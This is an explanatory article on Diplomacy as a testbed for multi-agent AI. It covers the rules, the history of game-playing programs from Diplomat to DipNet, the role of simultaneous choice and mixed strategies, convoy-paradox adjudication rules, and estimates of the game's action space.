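# Diplomacy as a benchmark for multi-agent AI: why a seven-player game without chance is hard

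## How Diplomacy is played and how it became an AI testbed

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Its American inventor, Allan Calhamer, completed the design in 1954 and published the game in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power and tries to capture a majority of the key provinces on the map. The game has no dice or cards. Players may negotiate privately with anyone, and may lie, before they write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment. All units are equally strong, so an advance against resistance takes superior numbers, and players often need a rival's units to reach them.

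AI researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s. The game has seven players whose interests partly overlap, whereas much of the best-known work on game-playing AI concerns two-player games such as chess and Go, where whatever helps one side hurts the other. Researchers use Diplomacy to study how self-interested agents (programs or people that choose their own actions) coordinate, trust and plan. They have attributed its difficulty to the absence of chance, the enormous number of possible moves, conflicts between a player's interests and an ally's, promises that nobody enforces, training methods that work for two players but fail for seven, and the need to negotiate in ordinary language. Some of these explanations are better than others, and judging them requires some knowledge of the rules.

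### The board and the year

The seven powers are Austria-Hungary (usually "Austria"), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Players go by the names of their powers. They assign the powers at random, and according to Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008) that is the only element of chance in the game.

The map has 75 land and water provinces. Thirty-four of the land provinces are supply centres, and each centre lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The game therefore starts with 22 units and 12 unoccupied centres. The first power to control 18 centres, one more than half, wins.

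A game year has two movement turns, Spring and Fall, beginning with Spring 1901. Units that lose a fight retreat at the end of the turn. Ownership of centres changes only after the Fall turn, when a power gains any centre its units occupy. It keeps a centre, even an empty one, until another power's unit occupies it at the end of a later Fall. In a sample game printed by Wizards of the Coast, a French army enters Spain in Spring 1901 and moves on to Portugal in the Fall, so France gains Portugal but not Spain.

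In the adjustments that follow, a power with more centres than units may build new units, but only in original home centres that it still controls and that are empty. A power with fewer centres than units must disband the surplus. When a power loses a centre, it therefore removes a unit, and the captor may add one. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, estimated that a power tends to hold about five centres once the 12 that start unoccupied have been taken. After that, it can grow only at the expense of a neighbour.

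### Four kinds of order

Each unit receives one order per turn. It can hold (stay where it is) or move to an adjacent province. Armies move on land, and fleets move on water and along coasts. Only one unit can occupy a province at a time. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, both stay where they were, which players call a standoff or a bounce. A lone attacker also fails against a lone defender that holds.

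Support breaks these deadlocks. A unit ordered to support stays in place and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence. It can do so only for a province that it could have entered itself, and the order must match what the other unit actually does. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead, the support has no effect. The supported unit may belong to any player, and its owner cannot refuse the help.

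Each unit in a fight counts as one, plus one for every valid support. The larger force wins, and a tie changes nothing. An opponent can cut a support by attacking the supporting unit, even if the attack fails. However, an attack from the province the support is aimed at cuts the support only if it drives the supporting unit out.

Fleets at sea can also convoy an army from one coast to another, and several fleets can form a chain. In an example from Wizards of the Coast, two English fleets and a French one carry an English army from London to Tunis in a single turn. If an enemy drives out a fleet that the route depends on, the army stays where it is.

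A defeated unit must retreat to an adjacent province. It may not enter an occupied province, the province its attacker came from, or a province that a bounce left empty that turn. If no province qualifies, the unit leaves the board. Players also write retreats and builds in secret, and they may not discuss them first.

### The fight for Burgundy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. France has armies in Paris and Marseille, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy is empty and borders Paris, Marseille and Munich. Piedmont borders Marseille but not Burgundy.

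Suppose France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy. If the German army in Munich holds, the French army moves in. If Germany orders Munich to Burgundy as well, the two armies are equally strong and both bounce. If France also orders Marseille to support Paris, the French attack has a strength of two against one and succeeds. But if Italy orders Piedmont to Marseille, that attack cuts the support, even though it is too weak to dislodge the French army there. Paris is back to a strength of one, and Burgundy stays empty.

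| Orders | French strength | German strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy; Munich holds | 1 | 0 | France enters |
| Paris and Munich both move to Burgundy | 1 | 1 | Bounce |
| The same, with Marseille supporting Paris | 2 | 1 | France enters |
| The same, with Italy attacking Marseille | 1 | 1 | Bounce |

Germany cannot produce the result in the last row alone. Its only army within reach of Burgundy is in Munich, which does not border Marseille, so that army cannot attack Marseille. Only Italy can hold France off, and it captures nothing by doing so. Italy must have another reason to help, such as wanting a weaker France or something Germany has promised for later.

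France can respond by swapping the roles of its armies, sending Marseille to Burgundy with support from Paris. The Italian army in Piedmont cannot reach Paris to cut that support, so France takes Burgundy by two to one. But if Italy attacks Marseille, its army now enters an empty supply centre. France's better choice depends on the orders Italy is writing at the same time. A player who always makes the same choice becomes easy to exploit, so, as Anthony and colleagues point out, good play requires a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities.

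### Messages, wins and draws

In the standard game, the players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They can talk privately in pairs, spread rumours and even sign documents, but none of it binds them. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that can be sent without penalty and bind nobody.

Players call messages "press", and the main variants of Diplomacy differ in how much press they allow. In no-press games, players can signal only through their orders. In public-press games, everyone sees every message. In full-press, the standard game, players negotiate privately and in free-form messages before each turn. In all three, orders stay secret until everyone has written them. Most AI research has used no-press, which lets a program learn to play without first learning a language.

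A player who reaches 18 centres wins the game outright, which is called a solo. The surviving players can also agree to stop and share a draw. In the large collection of human games assembled for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), about 60 percent ended in a draw and 40 percent in a solo. Several players are usually eliminated before the game ends. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical number at three or four.

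Draws are commonly scored in two ways. Draw-based scoring splits the points equally among the survivors, while centre-count scoring divides them in proportion to supply centres. If three powers draw with 16, 12 and 6 centres, each gets a third of the points under draw-based scoring, but centre-count scoring gives them about 47, 35 and 18 percent. The choice affects how people play. With equal shares, the two larger powers both gain by eliminating the smallest before agreeing to a draw, because each then gets half the points instead of a third. The smallest power's survival affects their scores under centre-count scoring only through the centres it holds.

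### Some terms from AI and game theory

A program's policy is the rule by which it turns a position into orders, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible choices. In imitation learning, engineers train a neural network on records of human games until it predicts well what a human would have ordered. In reinforcement learning, the program plays, receives a numerical reward for results such as captured centres or a win, and shifts its policy towards orders that earned more. In self-play, the program trains against copies of itself. A program that uses search when choosing a move tests candidate orders against likely replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and chooses the orders that lead to the best one.

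Two ideas from game theory recur in this work. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Even at an equilibrium, two Diplomacy players may both do better if they change their strategies together.

To compare two agents, researchers commonly play 1v6 matches, with one copy of agent A against six copies of agent B. If the two are equally good, A should average one seventh of the points, about 14.3 percent, over many games and all seven powers. Daniel Loeb, a mathematician who ran a Diplomacy programming project in Bordeaux in the 1990s, estimated in *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers* that establishing a similar improvement takes three or four times as many test games as in a two-player game.

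### From parlour game to testbed

Calhamer recounts in *The Invention of Diplomacy* that he started from a 1945 magazine article about the Congress of Vienna. It argued that several great powers of roughly equal strength keep the peace because the rest can unite against any aggressor. He found a similar mechanism in the card game Hearts, which he and his friends thought was best when everyone cooperated against the current leader. They also let all players share equally if two tied for the lead, which gave those hopelessly behind something to play for. The equal split of a draw in Diplomacy seems to come from that house rule. Calhamer got the idea for the number of pieces from chess, and the setting from a Harvard course on nineteenth-century Europe.

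The permission to lie, now the subject of much research, came up "almost incidentally". Calhamer thought it was realistic, and he thought it was by far the most workable option because a game that forced players to honour their alliances would need something like contract law. After the major companies turned him down, he paid for 500 sets himself in 1959. Hundreds of thousands of copies followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allan B. Calhamer dies at 81; inventor of Diplomacy game* (2013).

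The first serious Diplomacy program, Diplomat, could negotiate. Daniel Lehmann began work on a software player in 1985 at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and built Diplomat with Sarit Kraus, which took three programmers three years. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) describes how it handled offers. All messages were in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. In one sample message, England proposes an agreement with France against Germany. In another, Turkey announces an attack on Serbia and says that Russia will help and will move its Warsaw army to Galicia.

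When Diplomat received a general proposal like England's, it ran a quick check and kept talking if there was any chance of gain. For a detailed proposal, it worked out complete plans that fitted the terms, estimated what each side would gain, and compared that with its other options. It also assumed that an agreed detail remained in force until the partner said or did something to the contrary, as its builders had seen human negotiators do.

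Kraus and colleagues tested the program over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced human. Many opponents never guessed which player was the machine, though the formal language presumably helped disguise it. Diplomat signed 63 agreements and correctly predicted in 92 percent of cases whether its partner meant to keep them. These results are impressive for 1989, but the evidence is limited. A hundred seasons are fifty game years, perhaps a handful of full games. The 92 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how often partners kept their agreements. If they did so nine times in ten, a program that always predicted they would keep them would have scored nearly as well. A later account, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), describes the full architecture, which has five modules named after organs of government, including a Prime Minister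 and a Foreign Office. It repeats the claim that Diplomat consistently beat human players.

Loeb's group instead worked on strategy first. Its program played several no-press games and reached a three-way draw in one. Commercial versions were worse. David Norman, a programmer and Diplomacy player, complained that the Hasbro computer game of 2000 had trouble finding a way for England to take Norway in the first year.

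These efforts lacked a common place to compete. In 2002 a group of programmers set out to provide one with the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE. Norman's *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* describes a server that runs the game and a simple protocol through which any program, or a human at a map screen, can join. DAIDE also had a graded language for negotiation. At level 0 there is no press, at level 10 a program can propose peace or an alliance, at level 20 it can discuss particular moves, and by level 130 it can express most of what players talk about. Bot writers seldom went beyond level 0.

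Norman's own DumbBot, written in 15 hours, scored each province and chose orders from those scores with a little tactical analysis. It was, as far as he knew, the first program to win a solo against human opponents, in a small four-player variant where the humans fought one another and left it alone. He later told Diplomacy World that nine authors had produced ten bots, the best of which was Jason van Hal's Albert. As van Hal explains in *About the AI*, Albert considered each power's best moves, estimated how likely every power was to choose each set of orders, and revised those estimates repeatedly. For years it was the leading program in no-press play.

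DipGame, a second shared platform, came from a research institute in Barcelona and returned the focus to negotiation. Fabregues and Sierra (2011), in *DipGame*, argued that sophisticated theories of trust and argument among software agents were still being tested on toy examples. Diplomacy appealed to them partly because it has no dice or cards and all its units are equally strong. The outcome of a battle therefore depends only on how many units help each side, so the skills that matter are persuasion and judgement of character. The game also had a large community of human players to test agents against. DipGame's negotiation language had eight levels, from simple deals through feelings and explanations to full argument.

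All of these programs followed rules that people had written. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues instead trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate human play, using a collection of more than 150,000 games. One DipNet won 75 percent of its games against six DumbBots and 29 percent against six Alberts. A single Albert playing against six DipNets won 6 percent of its games and was eliminated in 81 percent. DipNet was clearly the stronger program, since these figures count only solo wins and equal players would each have won at most one seventh of the games, or fewer if some games had no winner.

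Paquette and colleagues opened their paper by describing Diplomacy as a "non-stochastic, non-cooperative" game in which players gain resources through a mixture of teamwork and betrayal. "Non-stochastic" means that nothing in the outcome of a turn is random. "Non-cooperative" is a technical term meaning that each player chooses separately and no outside authority enforces agreements, though players can still work together. They argue that the two properties are connected, because a player in trouble can hope for a lucky roll in other games but can rely only on the other players in Diplomacy. A year later, Anthony and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described the game in much the same way, with no dice, simultaneous orders, and alliances that a player must form in order to win.

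## No dice, yet no certainty: what the absence of chance means

Diplomacy has no randomness, so the current position and the players' orders completely determine the next position. Anthony and colleagues write this as a function, T(s, a), where s is the position and a is the joint action, the set of orders from all seven players. In a game with dice, the position and the moves determine only the probabilities of the possible results.

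The function takes every player's orders as input, but each player knows only their own. In an example from Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), Austria has armies in Serbia and Vienna and wants to keep both where they are while blocking Budapest, which lies between them. It orders both armies to Budapest, expecting them to bounce. But Russia orders its army in Galicia to support the move from Serbia. That move now has a strength of two against one, so the army enters Budapest and leaves Serbia empty. Austria could not have worked out this result from its own orders, even though nothing random happened.

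The draw for powers is the only random element, and it matters. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2 percent of the time and Italy 3.6 percent. After the draw, even the tie-breaks are fixed. If a player fails to order a required removal, the 2023 rules select a unit by its distance from that power's supply centres, then by type, with fleets before armies, and then by the alphabetical order of the provinces.

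### Where the uncertainty comes from

A player can be uncertain because of chance, such as a die roll or a shuffled deck. A player can also lack information that an opponent has, such as which cards the opponent holds. When everyone moves at once, no player knows what the others are choosing. Poker has chance and hidden cards, rock-paper-scissors has only simultaneous choice, and chess has none of the three.

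On the board, Diplomacy is like rock-paper-scissors in that players choose simultaneously and nothing else is hidden. Everyone can see every unit and centre, and can read every order after each turn. Full-press play adds hidden information because Germany, for example, does not know what Russia has promised Austria in private. Game theorists often treat simultaneous choices as hidden information too, since a player who cannot see a rival's order is in the same position whether or not the rival has already written it. Separating the two is still useful in Diplomacy because orders become public within minutes, while private conversations may never become public.

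Retreats show the effect of simultaneous choice without negotiation, because players write them without talking. If players order two units to retreat to the same province, both units leave the board.

Anthony and colleagues' program deals with this uncertainty by testing each candidate set of orders against sampled orders for the other six players and averaging the results. In a game with dice, it would also have to average over the rolls, but in Diplomacy the variation comes entirely from the other players. The program tests every candidate against the same samples, so that none looks better just because it faced weaker opposing orders.

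### Why good players randomise

Suppose an attacker has one army that can reach either of two empty supply centres. The defender, who owns both centres, has one army that can also reach either. If the two armies go to the same centre, they bounce and the defender keeps it. If they go to different centres, the attacker captures one. Let one centre be worth 2 and the other 1, perhaps because the richer one is also a place where the defender can build. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, so this small game is zero-sum. The attacker's gains are:

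| | Defender guards the richer centre | Defender guards the poorer centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the richer centre | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker strikes the poorer centre | 1 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the defender guards the richer centre. On average, an attacker gains 2(1 − q) by striking that centre and q by striking the poorer one, and will choose whichever gain is larger. As q rises, the first gain falls and the second grows, so the defender minimises the larger one by making them equal. Solving 2(1 − q) = q gives q = 2/3, and the attacker then expects to gain 2/3 with either choice.

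Let p be the probability that the attacker strikes the richer centre. A defender who guards it loses 1 − p on average, and one who guards the poorer centre loses 2p. The attacker does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an expected gain of 2/3 again. Neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker strikes the poorer centre two times out of three because the defender is usually guarding the richer one.

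A predictable player does worse. An attacker known to strike the richer centre every time gains nothing, and a defender known to guard it every time loses 1 instead of an average of 2/3. Tossing a fair coin is not good enough either. If the defender chooses that way, the attacker can gain 1 on average by always striking the richer centre. If the attacker does, the defender can hold the average loss to 1/2 by always guarding the richer centre.

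The equilibrium probabilities protect a player against an opponent who has worked out their habits, but they are not always the most profitable choice. An attacker who is sure that the defender will guard the richer centre should take the poorer one. A real position also involves five other players and many later turns, so the values are harder to work out than in this example.

Even here, where both players choose perfectly and nobody rolls a die, the results vary. The attacker gains 2 with probability 1/9, 1 with probability 4/9, and nothing with probability 4/9. Seven programs that never randomised would replay the same game whenever they were assigned the same powers. Comparing programs that do randomise takes many games, and Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 for some of their pairings.

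### Do players need trust because there are no dice?

Paquette and colleagues reasonably link the lack of dice to the need for trust. In Diplomacy, a lone attack on a lone defender always fails. If it succeeded on a roll of six, a player without allies could keep attacking and hope.

Diplomacy players need partners because they have few units, all of equal strength, and can support one another's units. The absence of dice cannot be the main reason, since chess has no dice either and a chess player needs no partner. Adding dice to Diplomacy would weaken this dependence without ending it. A player without allies can also still gamble. The attacker in the guessing game expects to gain 2/3 without help, as long as the defender sometimes guards the wrong centre.

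A second possible link between dice and trust is that, without dice, a player whose plan fails can tell who was responsible. Suppose England has promised to support a French attack, and France thinks there is an 80 percent chance that England will keep its word. If the attack fails, how likely should France now think it is that England gave the support?

Suppose first that a game has dice and that orders stay secret even after the turn. France attacks with a promise of support from England. Supported attacks succeed three times in four, and unsupported attacks one time in four. In 100 such turns, England gives its support 80 times, and 20 of those attacks fail. It withholds support 20 times, and 15 of those attacks fail. England kept its promise in 20 of the 35 failures, so after a failed attack France should still put the chance that England supported it at about 57 percent.

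Without dice, but with orders still secret, a failed attack would prove that England broke its promise if supported attacks always succeeded and unsupported ones always failed. In Diplomacy, however, a third player can cut the support. If that happens one time in four, 20 of the 80 supported attacks fail, along with all 20 unsupported ones, so when an attack fails, there is a 50 percent chance that England kept its word. The result is then about as hard to interpret as it was with dice.

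Diplomacy avoids this problem because the players reveal all orders at the end of the turn, so France can read what England wrote. France could do the same in a game with dice if the orders were public there too. Players can therefore see a broken promise mainly because orders are published, and the lack of dice matters less than Paquette and colleagues suggest.

Players cannot always tell from the published orders who is to blame. In another example from Renegade Game Studios, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Russia orders its army to hold, so nothing moves, and Germany can see from the orders that Russia lied. But suppose Russia had ordered the army to Silesia and an Austrian army had bounced it there. The board would look the same, and Russia would appear to have kept its word. If Russia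 had privately asked Austria to cause the bounce, it would still have deceived Germany, but Germany could not tell that from the orders.

Mistakes also make it hard to judge an ally's intent. Under the 2023 rules, a legal order counts even if the player wrote it by accident, and a unit with no order or an illegal one stays where it is. Spain has two coasts, and if a fleet moves to the north coast while the supporting order names the south coast, the support is void. An ally who writes the wrong coast may have been careless or may have wanted the move to fail, and can claim carelessness either way.

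A broken promise is still much better evidence about a partner than a failed dice roll. France learns nothing about England from a bad roll, and it has no effect on the next one. But when England breaks a promise, the same person will write England's next orders. How much France should conclude depends on how plausible an innocent explanation is. Players do not always weigh this calmly, and Paquette and colleagues mention moves that people make out of revenge for "a perceived slight".

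Their experiments also suggest how much the published orders add to what the board shows. DipNet, their imitation-trained network, receives both the position and the orders from the last movement turn, which it can use to infer who is allied with whom. It predicted 61.3 percent of human players' individual orders when given the correct preceding ones, while a version that saw only the board predicted 60.3 percent. The gap was larger for support orders late in a long list. For the sixteenth unit in the sequence, DipNet predicted 32.2 percent of support orders and the board-only version 25.9 percent. These figures include support between units of the same power, so they only indirectly measure what players learn about their allies.

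### When the rules give two answers, or none

The function T is supposed to give one next position for every possible set of orders, but the ordinary rules do not determine one for a few combinations involving convoys.

Diplomacy's basic rules can allow two different outcomes from the same orders. Suppose a French fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea is convoying an army from Tunis to Naples, while an Italian fleet attacks the French fleet from the Ionian Sea with support from another Italian fleet in Naples. If the army gets through, its attack on Naples cuts the support, so the Italian attack fails at one against one and the French fleet stays to carry the army. If the army does not get through, the support stands, so Italy drives out the French fleet by two to one and the army has no transport.

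The 2023 rulebook handles this case with a special exception. A convoyed army cannot cut support for an attack on a fleet that its own convoy needs, so Italy wins. According to The Alexandrian, a games website, the 1971 rulebook already had a rule meant to resolve such cases.

The exception leaves gaps, as a player explains in *Think you're a good Diplomacy adjudicator?* after meeting a paradox of this kind in a real game. Suppose a Turkish fleet in the Ionian Sea convoys an army from Greece to Tunis. Austria attacks that fleet with a strength of two, while an Italian fleet in Tunis supports the Turkish fleet in place. If the army reaches Tunis, it cuts the Italian support and Austria drives out the Turkish fleet, so the convoy fails and the army cannot have reached Tunis. If the army does not reach Tunis, the support stands, the Turkish fleet survives at two against two, and nothing stops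 the army. Neither outcome is consistent, and the exception does not help because it covers only support for an attack, while Italy is supporting a defence.

In *The Math of Adjudication*, Lucas Kruijswijk analyses these cases as loops of orders that depend on one another. The convoy depends on the battle at sea, the battle depends on the support, and the support depends on the convoy. The number of consistent outcomes depends on how many links in the loop are reversals, where one order's success means another's failure. In the Naples example, a successful convoy defeats the support, successful support helps the attack, and a successful attack defeats the convoy. The two reversals cancel out, so the outcome is consistent whether the convoy succeeds or fails. In the Tunis example, successful support defeats the attack instead of helping it, which makes three reversals, so neither outcome is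 consistent.

Loops are not always a problem. Three units can move in a circle, each into the province the next is leaving. It would be consistent for all of them to move or for all of them to stay, and under the rules they all move. Kruijswijk also proved that when a loop has exactly one consistent outcome, a program that can settle orders from partial information will find it.

Programs that run Diplomacy games, known as adjudicators, need a result for the other loops as well. Their authors have considered several conventions:

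| Convention | What it does | Result at Naples | Can it change cases that were already clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 rule | A convoyed army cannot cut support for or against any convoying fleet | Italy drives out the French fleet | Yes |
| Szykman rule | In a paradox, the convoying fleet holds instead of convoying | Italy drives out the French fleet | No |
| All Hold | Every unit in the paradox holds | Nobody moves | No |

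The 1982 rule was written to cover a case that the older wording did not, in which two convoys each protect the other's fleet. The *Library of Diplomacy Tactics*, from The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine for Diplomacy players, gives an example of the rule's side effects. A French fleet in Spain supports a French fleet in the Mid-Atlantic that is convoying an army, and Italy attacks Spain with a convoyed army. There is no paradox, and the Italian attack would normally cut the support. Under the 1982 rule the support survives, even if Italy drives the supporting fleet out of Spain. Kruijswijk objects in *Convoy Paradoxes* that a player could exploit this by ordering a convoy merely to protect a fleet.

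In 1999, The Diplomatic Pouch asked its readers how to resolve the convoy paradox. According to the magazine's *About the Convoy Paradox Resolution*, 216 of 298 voters, or 72.5 percent, preferred the rule proposed by Simon Szykman. Several readers noticed that his wording treated the convoyed army as if it had been ordered to hold, which would have let it receive support that a moving army cannot get. He changed the rule so that the fleet holds instead. Kruijswijk recommended this rule in his collection of test cases for adjudicators, and every later adjudicator he knew of followed it.

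The older programs differ. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The DPjudge Adjudication Algorithm* uses the 1982 approach, and an early email program, the Ken Lowe judge, has its own procedure. In one known paradox, the printed rules leave a French fleet in the English Channel, whereas the Ken Lowe judge lets Germany drive it out. The same orders can therefore lead to different positions on different servers, but this comes from differences in the rules, not from chance. Once the players have agreed on a program, their orders fully determine the next position.

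The disagreements seldom affect play, since Kruijswijk expects only the simplest paradox to occur in practice. He was still revising his test cases in *Version 3.0 of DATC published* (Kruijswijk, 2024), where he reports changing his mind about convoys between neighbouring provinces, a question he considered almost irrelevant to actual play.

AI researchers nevertheless have to check that their programs are playing the same game. DeepMind released the agents of Anthony and colleagues without an adjudicator, so users must supply their own. The release includes recorded games and tests for checking whether a user's adjudicator reproduces DeepMind's results. DeepMind also notes that its version permits long convoys, which Paquette and colleagues had disallowed.

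## How many moves there are: the map, the orders and the joint action space

Every joint action in Diplomacy leads to one definite position, but there are far too many joint actions for a computer to try them all. Papers on the game usually make this point with a single enormous number, and the numbers differ widely because they count different things. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What it counts | Rough size |
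|---|---|---|
| Orders per unit | The legal orders for one army or fleet | 10 in the opening, 26 on average |
| Actions per player | The complete sets of orders one player can write | 10^3 in the opening, 10^7 with five units, 10^24 with 17 |
| Joint actions per turn | The combinations of all seven players' sets | 10^22 in the opening, 10^46 in a typical turn |
| Game tree | The possible sequences of joint actions over a whole game | 10^900 |

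(10^3 is a thousand, and 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

### Counting France's first orders

In the opening position, the French army in Paris has 11 legal orders. It can hold or move to Brest, Picardy, Burgundy or Gascony. It can support the French fleet in neighbouring Brest as it holds. It can also support five moves into bordering provinces: the fleet in Brest to Picardy or Gascony, the army in Marseille to Burgundy or Gascony, and the German army in Munich to Burgundy. The fleet in Brest has 9 legal orders and the army in Marseille has 10. France can combine these freely, so it has 11 × 9 × 10 = 990 possible actions, where an action is a complete set of one player's orders.

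The number of orders grows as units come closer together, because each new neighbour gives a unit more moves and positions to support. Suppose the German army has advanced from Munich to Burgundy and an English fleet has entered the English Channel. The army in Paris can no longer support a move from Munich, but it can support the German army in place or into Picardy or Gascony, and the English fleet into Brest or Picardy. The army in Paris now has 15 legal orders, although it can still move to only four provinces.

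Paquette and colleagues put the average at 26 possible orders per unit. Calhamer expected each power to have about five units once the unoccupied centres had been captured, which would give a player around 26^5, or 12 million, possible actions. Each further unit multiplies the total by 26, so 17 units give 26^17, or about 10^24. These figures are rough because they assume every unit has the average number of orders. Two units with 10 and 42 possible orders also average 26, but they allow 420 combinations, not 676.

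### Seventeen units, not thirty-four

One player can command at most 17 units, because a power that reaches 18 centres wins before it can build an eighteenth. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives this figure. Paquette and colleagues also wrote that a single player may have up to 34 units, but according to Wizards of the Coast that is the limit for the whole board. Later papers have repeated the error, including *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language model trained to play the game.

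The mistake makes a large difference, because doubling the number of units squares the number of actions. With 34 units, a player would have 26^34, or about 10^48, possible actions instead of 10^24.

Some papers also do not clearly separate one player's possible actions from the joint actions of all seven. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the number of legal actions for a player is "often" above 10^20. At 26 orders per unit, a player would need 15 units to have that many, and only a player close to winning has 15. As a count of joint actions, however, 10^20 is too low even for the first turn. Xu and colleagues give more than 10^64 choices per turn and attribute this to the number of units each player controls, but 10^64 is an estimate for all seven players together.

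### From one turn to a whole game

That estimate comes from Anthony and colleagues, who replayed 21,831 no-press games from the human collection and counted the legal orders at every turn. The 22 units in the opening have only about 10 orders each, and together they have 10^22.3 joint actions. Using the average of 26 orders per unit instead would give 26^22, or about 10^31, which is too high by a factor of several hundred million.

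Later turns have more joint actions. The median movement turn had 10^45.8, and the largest had 10^64.3. Even if all 34 units were on the board in the largest case, each would have needed about 78 possible orders to choose from. Anthony and colleagues give the range as 10^21 to 10^64 and do not explain why the lower figure is below their own count for the opening.

The size of the game tree can be estimated by multiplying the numbers of joint actions at each turn of a game. A three-turn game with 4, 2 and 3 joint actions would give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The median over the human games was 10^896.8, rounded to 10^900. This agrees with the figures for single turns, since the median game had 20 movement turns, and 20 turns with 10^45.8 joint actions each would give 10^916.

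The method assumes that the paths players didn't take would have offered about as many choices as the one they did. The estimate also depends heavily on the length of the game. The longest game had 157 movement turns and produced an estimate of 10^7478, which is why Anthony and colleagues report the median instead of the mean. When they cut long games off after 20 movement turns, the largest estimate fell to 10^1006.7. Other games pull the estimates down because the players used a draw to cancel them after a couple of turns. Strictly speaking, the game tree is infinite, because the rules allow unlimited turns and repeated positions.

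### Why the totals mislead

Many of these joint actions lead to the same position. Suppose France orders Paris to Burgundy and the fleet in Brest to the English Channel. The army in Marseille has ten legal orders, five of them supports. Supporting Paris or Brest into Gascony has the same effect as holding, since neither unit is going there. Two more supports are for foreign moves, and matter only if Germany moves to Burgundy or Italy moves from Venice to Piedmont. The fifth supports Paris into Burgundy, which France has ordered, but it changes nothing if no other unit tries to enter Burgundy.

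Distance between units also reduces the number of choices a player has to compare. If a player has two groups of units at opposite ends of the map, each with 1,000 possible sets of orders, there are a million combinations. But if neither group affects the other this turn, and their gains add up, the player can choose the best set for each group separately and look at only 2,000 sets.

Good orders are hard to find because they often depend on one another. Supporting a move has no effect unless that move is also ordered, and it may be another player's. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France looks strong, but Austria has two sets of orders, and only two, that drive a French unit out of Tyrolia. A program choosing legal orders at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. Changing a single order in either set may make the attack fail, so a program that tries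 orders one by one gets little indication that it is close.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested a way around this. Their program took a good action it had already found, picked a random place on the map, and gave new random orders only to the player's units next to that place. This keeps most of a good plan and changes the orders of units that probably need to work together. In a two-player version of the game, adding these local changes during training raised the program's Elo rating (the scale used in chess) by 96 points, compared with 29 for adding entirely random actions.

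Estimating how good a known action is is much easier than finding a good one, because a sample of the other players' replies is enough for an estimate. The typical error depends on how much the results vary and on the sample size, and quadrupling the sample halves it. The error does not depend directly on the number of joint actions.

Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested how many samples are needed to estimate an action's expected results in Diplomacy. They estimated the results for all seven powers from samples of different sizes, repeated each estimate 50 times, and compared the results with an estimate from 2,500 samples. Modest samples were enough in the positions they examined. But sampling opponents' replies cannot reveal a strong action that the program never considered, so most methods for dealing with the game's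 size concern how to find candidate actions.

### DipNet gives orders one unit at a time

A neural network cannot have a separate output for each of 10^24 actions, so DipNet chooses orders one unit at a time. Its dataset contains 156,468 human games: 105,266 full-press games with the messages left out, 33,279 no-press games, 1,290 public-press games, and 16,633 games on other maps.

DipNet represents the map as a graph whose points are the 75 provinces plus the six separate coasts of Spain, Bulgaria and St Petersburg, and whose lines are borders. Each point has a list of numbers that records the type of province, any unit there and its owner, and the owner of any supply centre. A second list records the latest movement orders. The network processes these lists in a series of layers, each of which mixes every point's numbers with those of its neighbours. After one layer, the numbers for Paris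 contain information about Burgundy, and after two they contain information about Munich.

The full network has 16 layers, but using fewer barely lowers its accuracy on individual orders. Under the same conditions, accuracy was 61.3 percent with 16 layers, 61.2 percent with 8 and 60.3 percent with 2. Paquette and colleagues suggest that more than 8 layers do not help because the most distant places on the map are 8 steps apart. The result with 2 layers suggests that most of the information needed to predict an order is close to the unit.

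A second part of the network writes the orders. It works across the map roughly from top left to bottom right, so that it usually handles neighbouring units together. For each unit, it uses the numbers for that province and what it has already ordered, rules out illegal orders, and assigns a probability to each of the rest. The probability of a complete action is the product of these steps:

P(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₇) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁) × … × P(a₁₇ given a₁ to a₁₆)

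For 17 units with 26 orders each, the network compares 17 × 26 = 442 orders. The formula still allows it to represent coordinated plans, because each order's probability can depend on all the earlier orders.

Choosing orders one at a time does not guarantee that the network will find the best plan, or even the one it considers most likely. Suppose human players in some position choose among three plans. In 30 percent of cases, Paris moves to Burgundy with support from Marseille. In another 30 percent, Paris moves to Burgundy while Marseille moves to Spain. In the remaining 40 percent, Paris moves to Picardy and Marseille to Burgundy. A network that always takes the most likely next order starts with Paris to Burgundy, at 60 percent, which rules out the most common plan and leaves only the two 30 percent plans.

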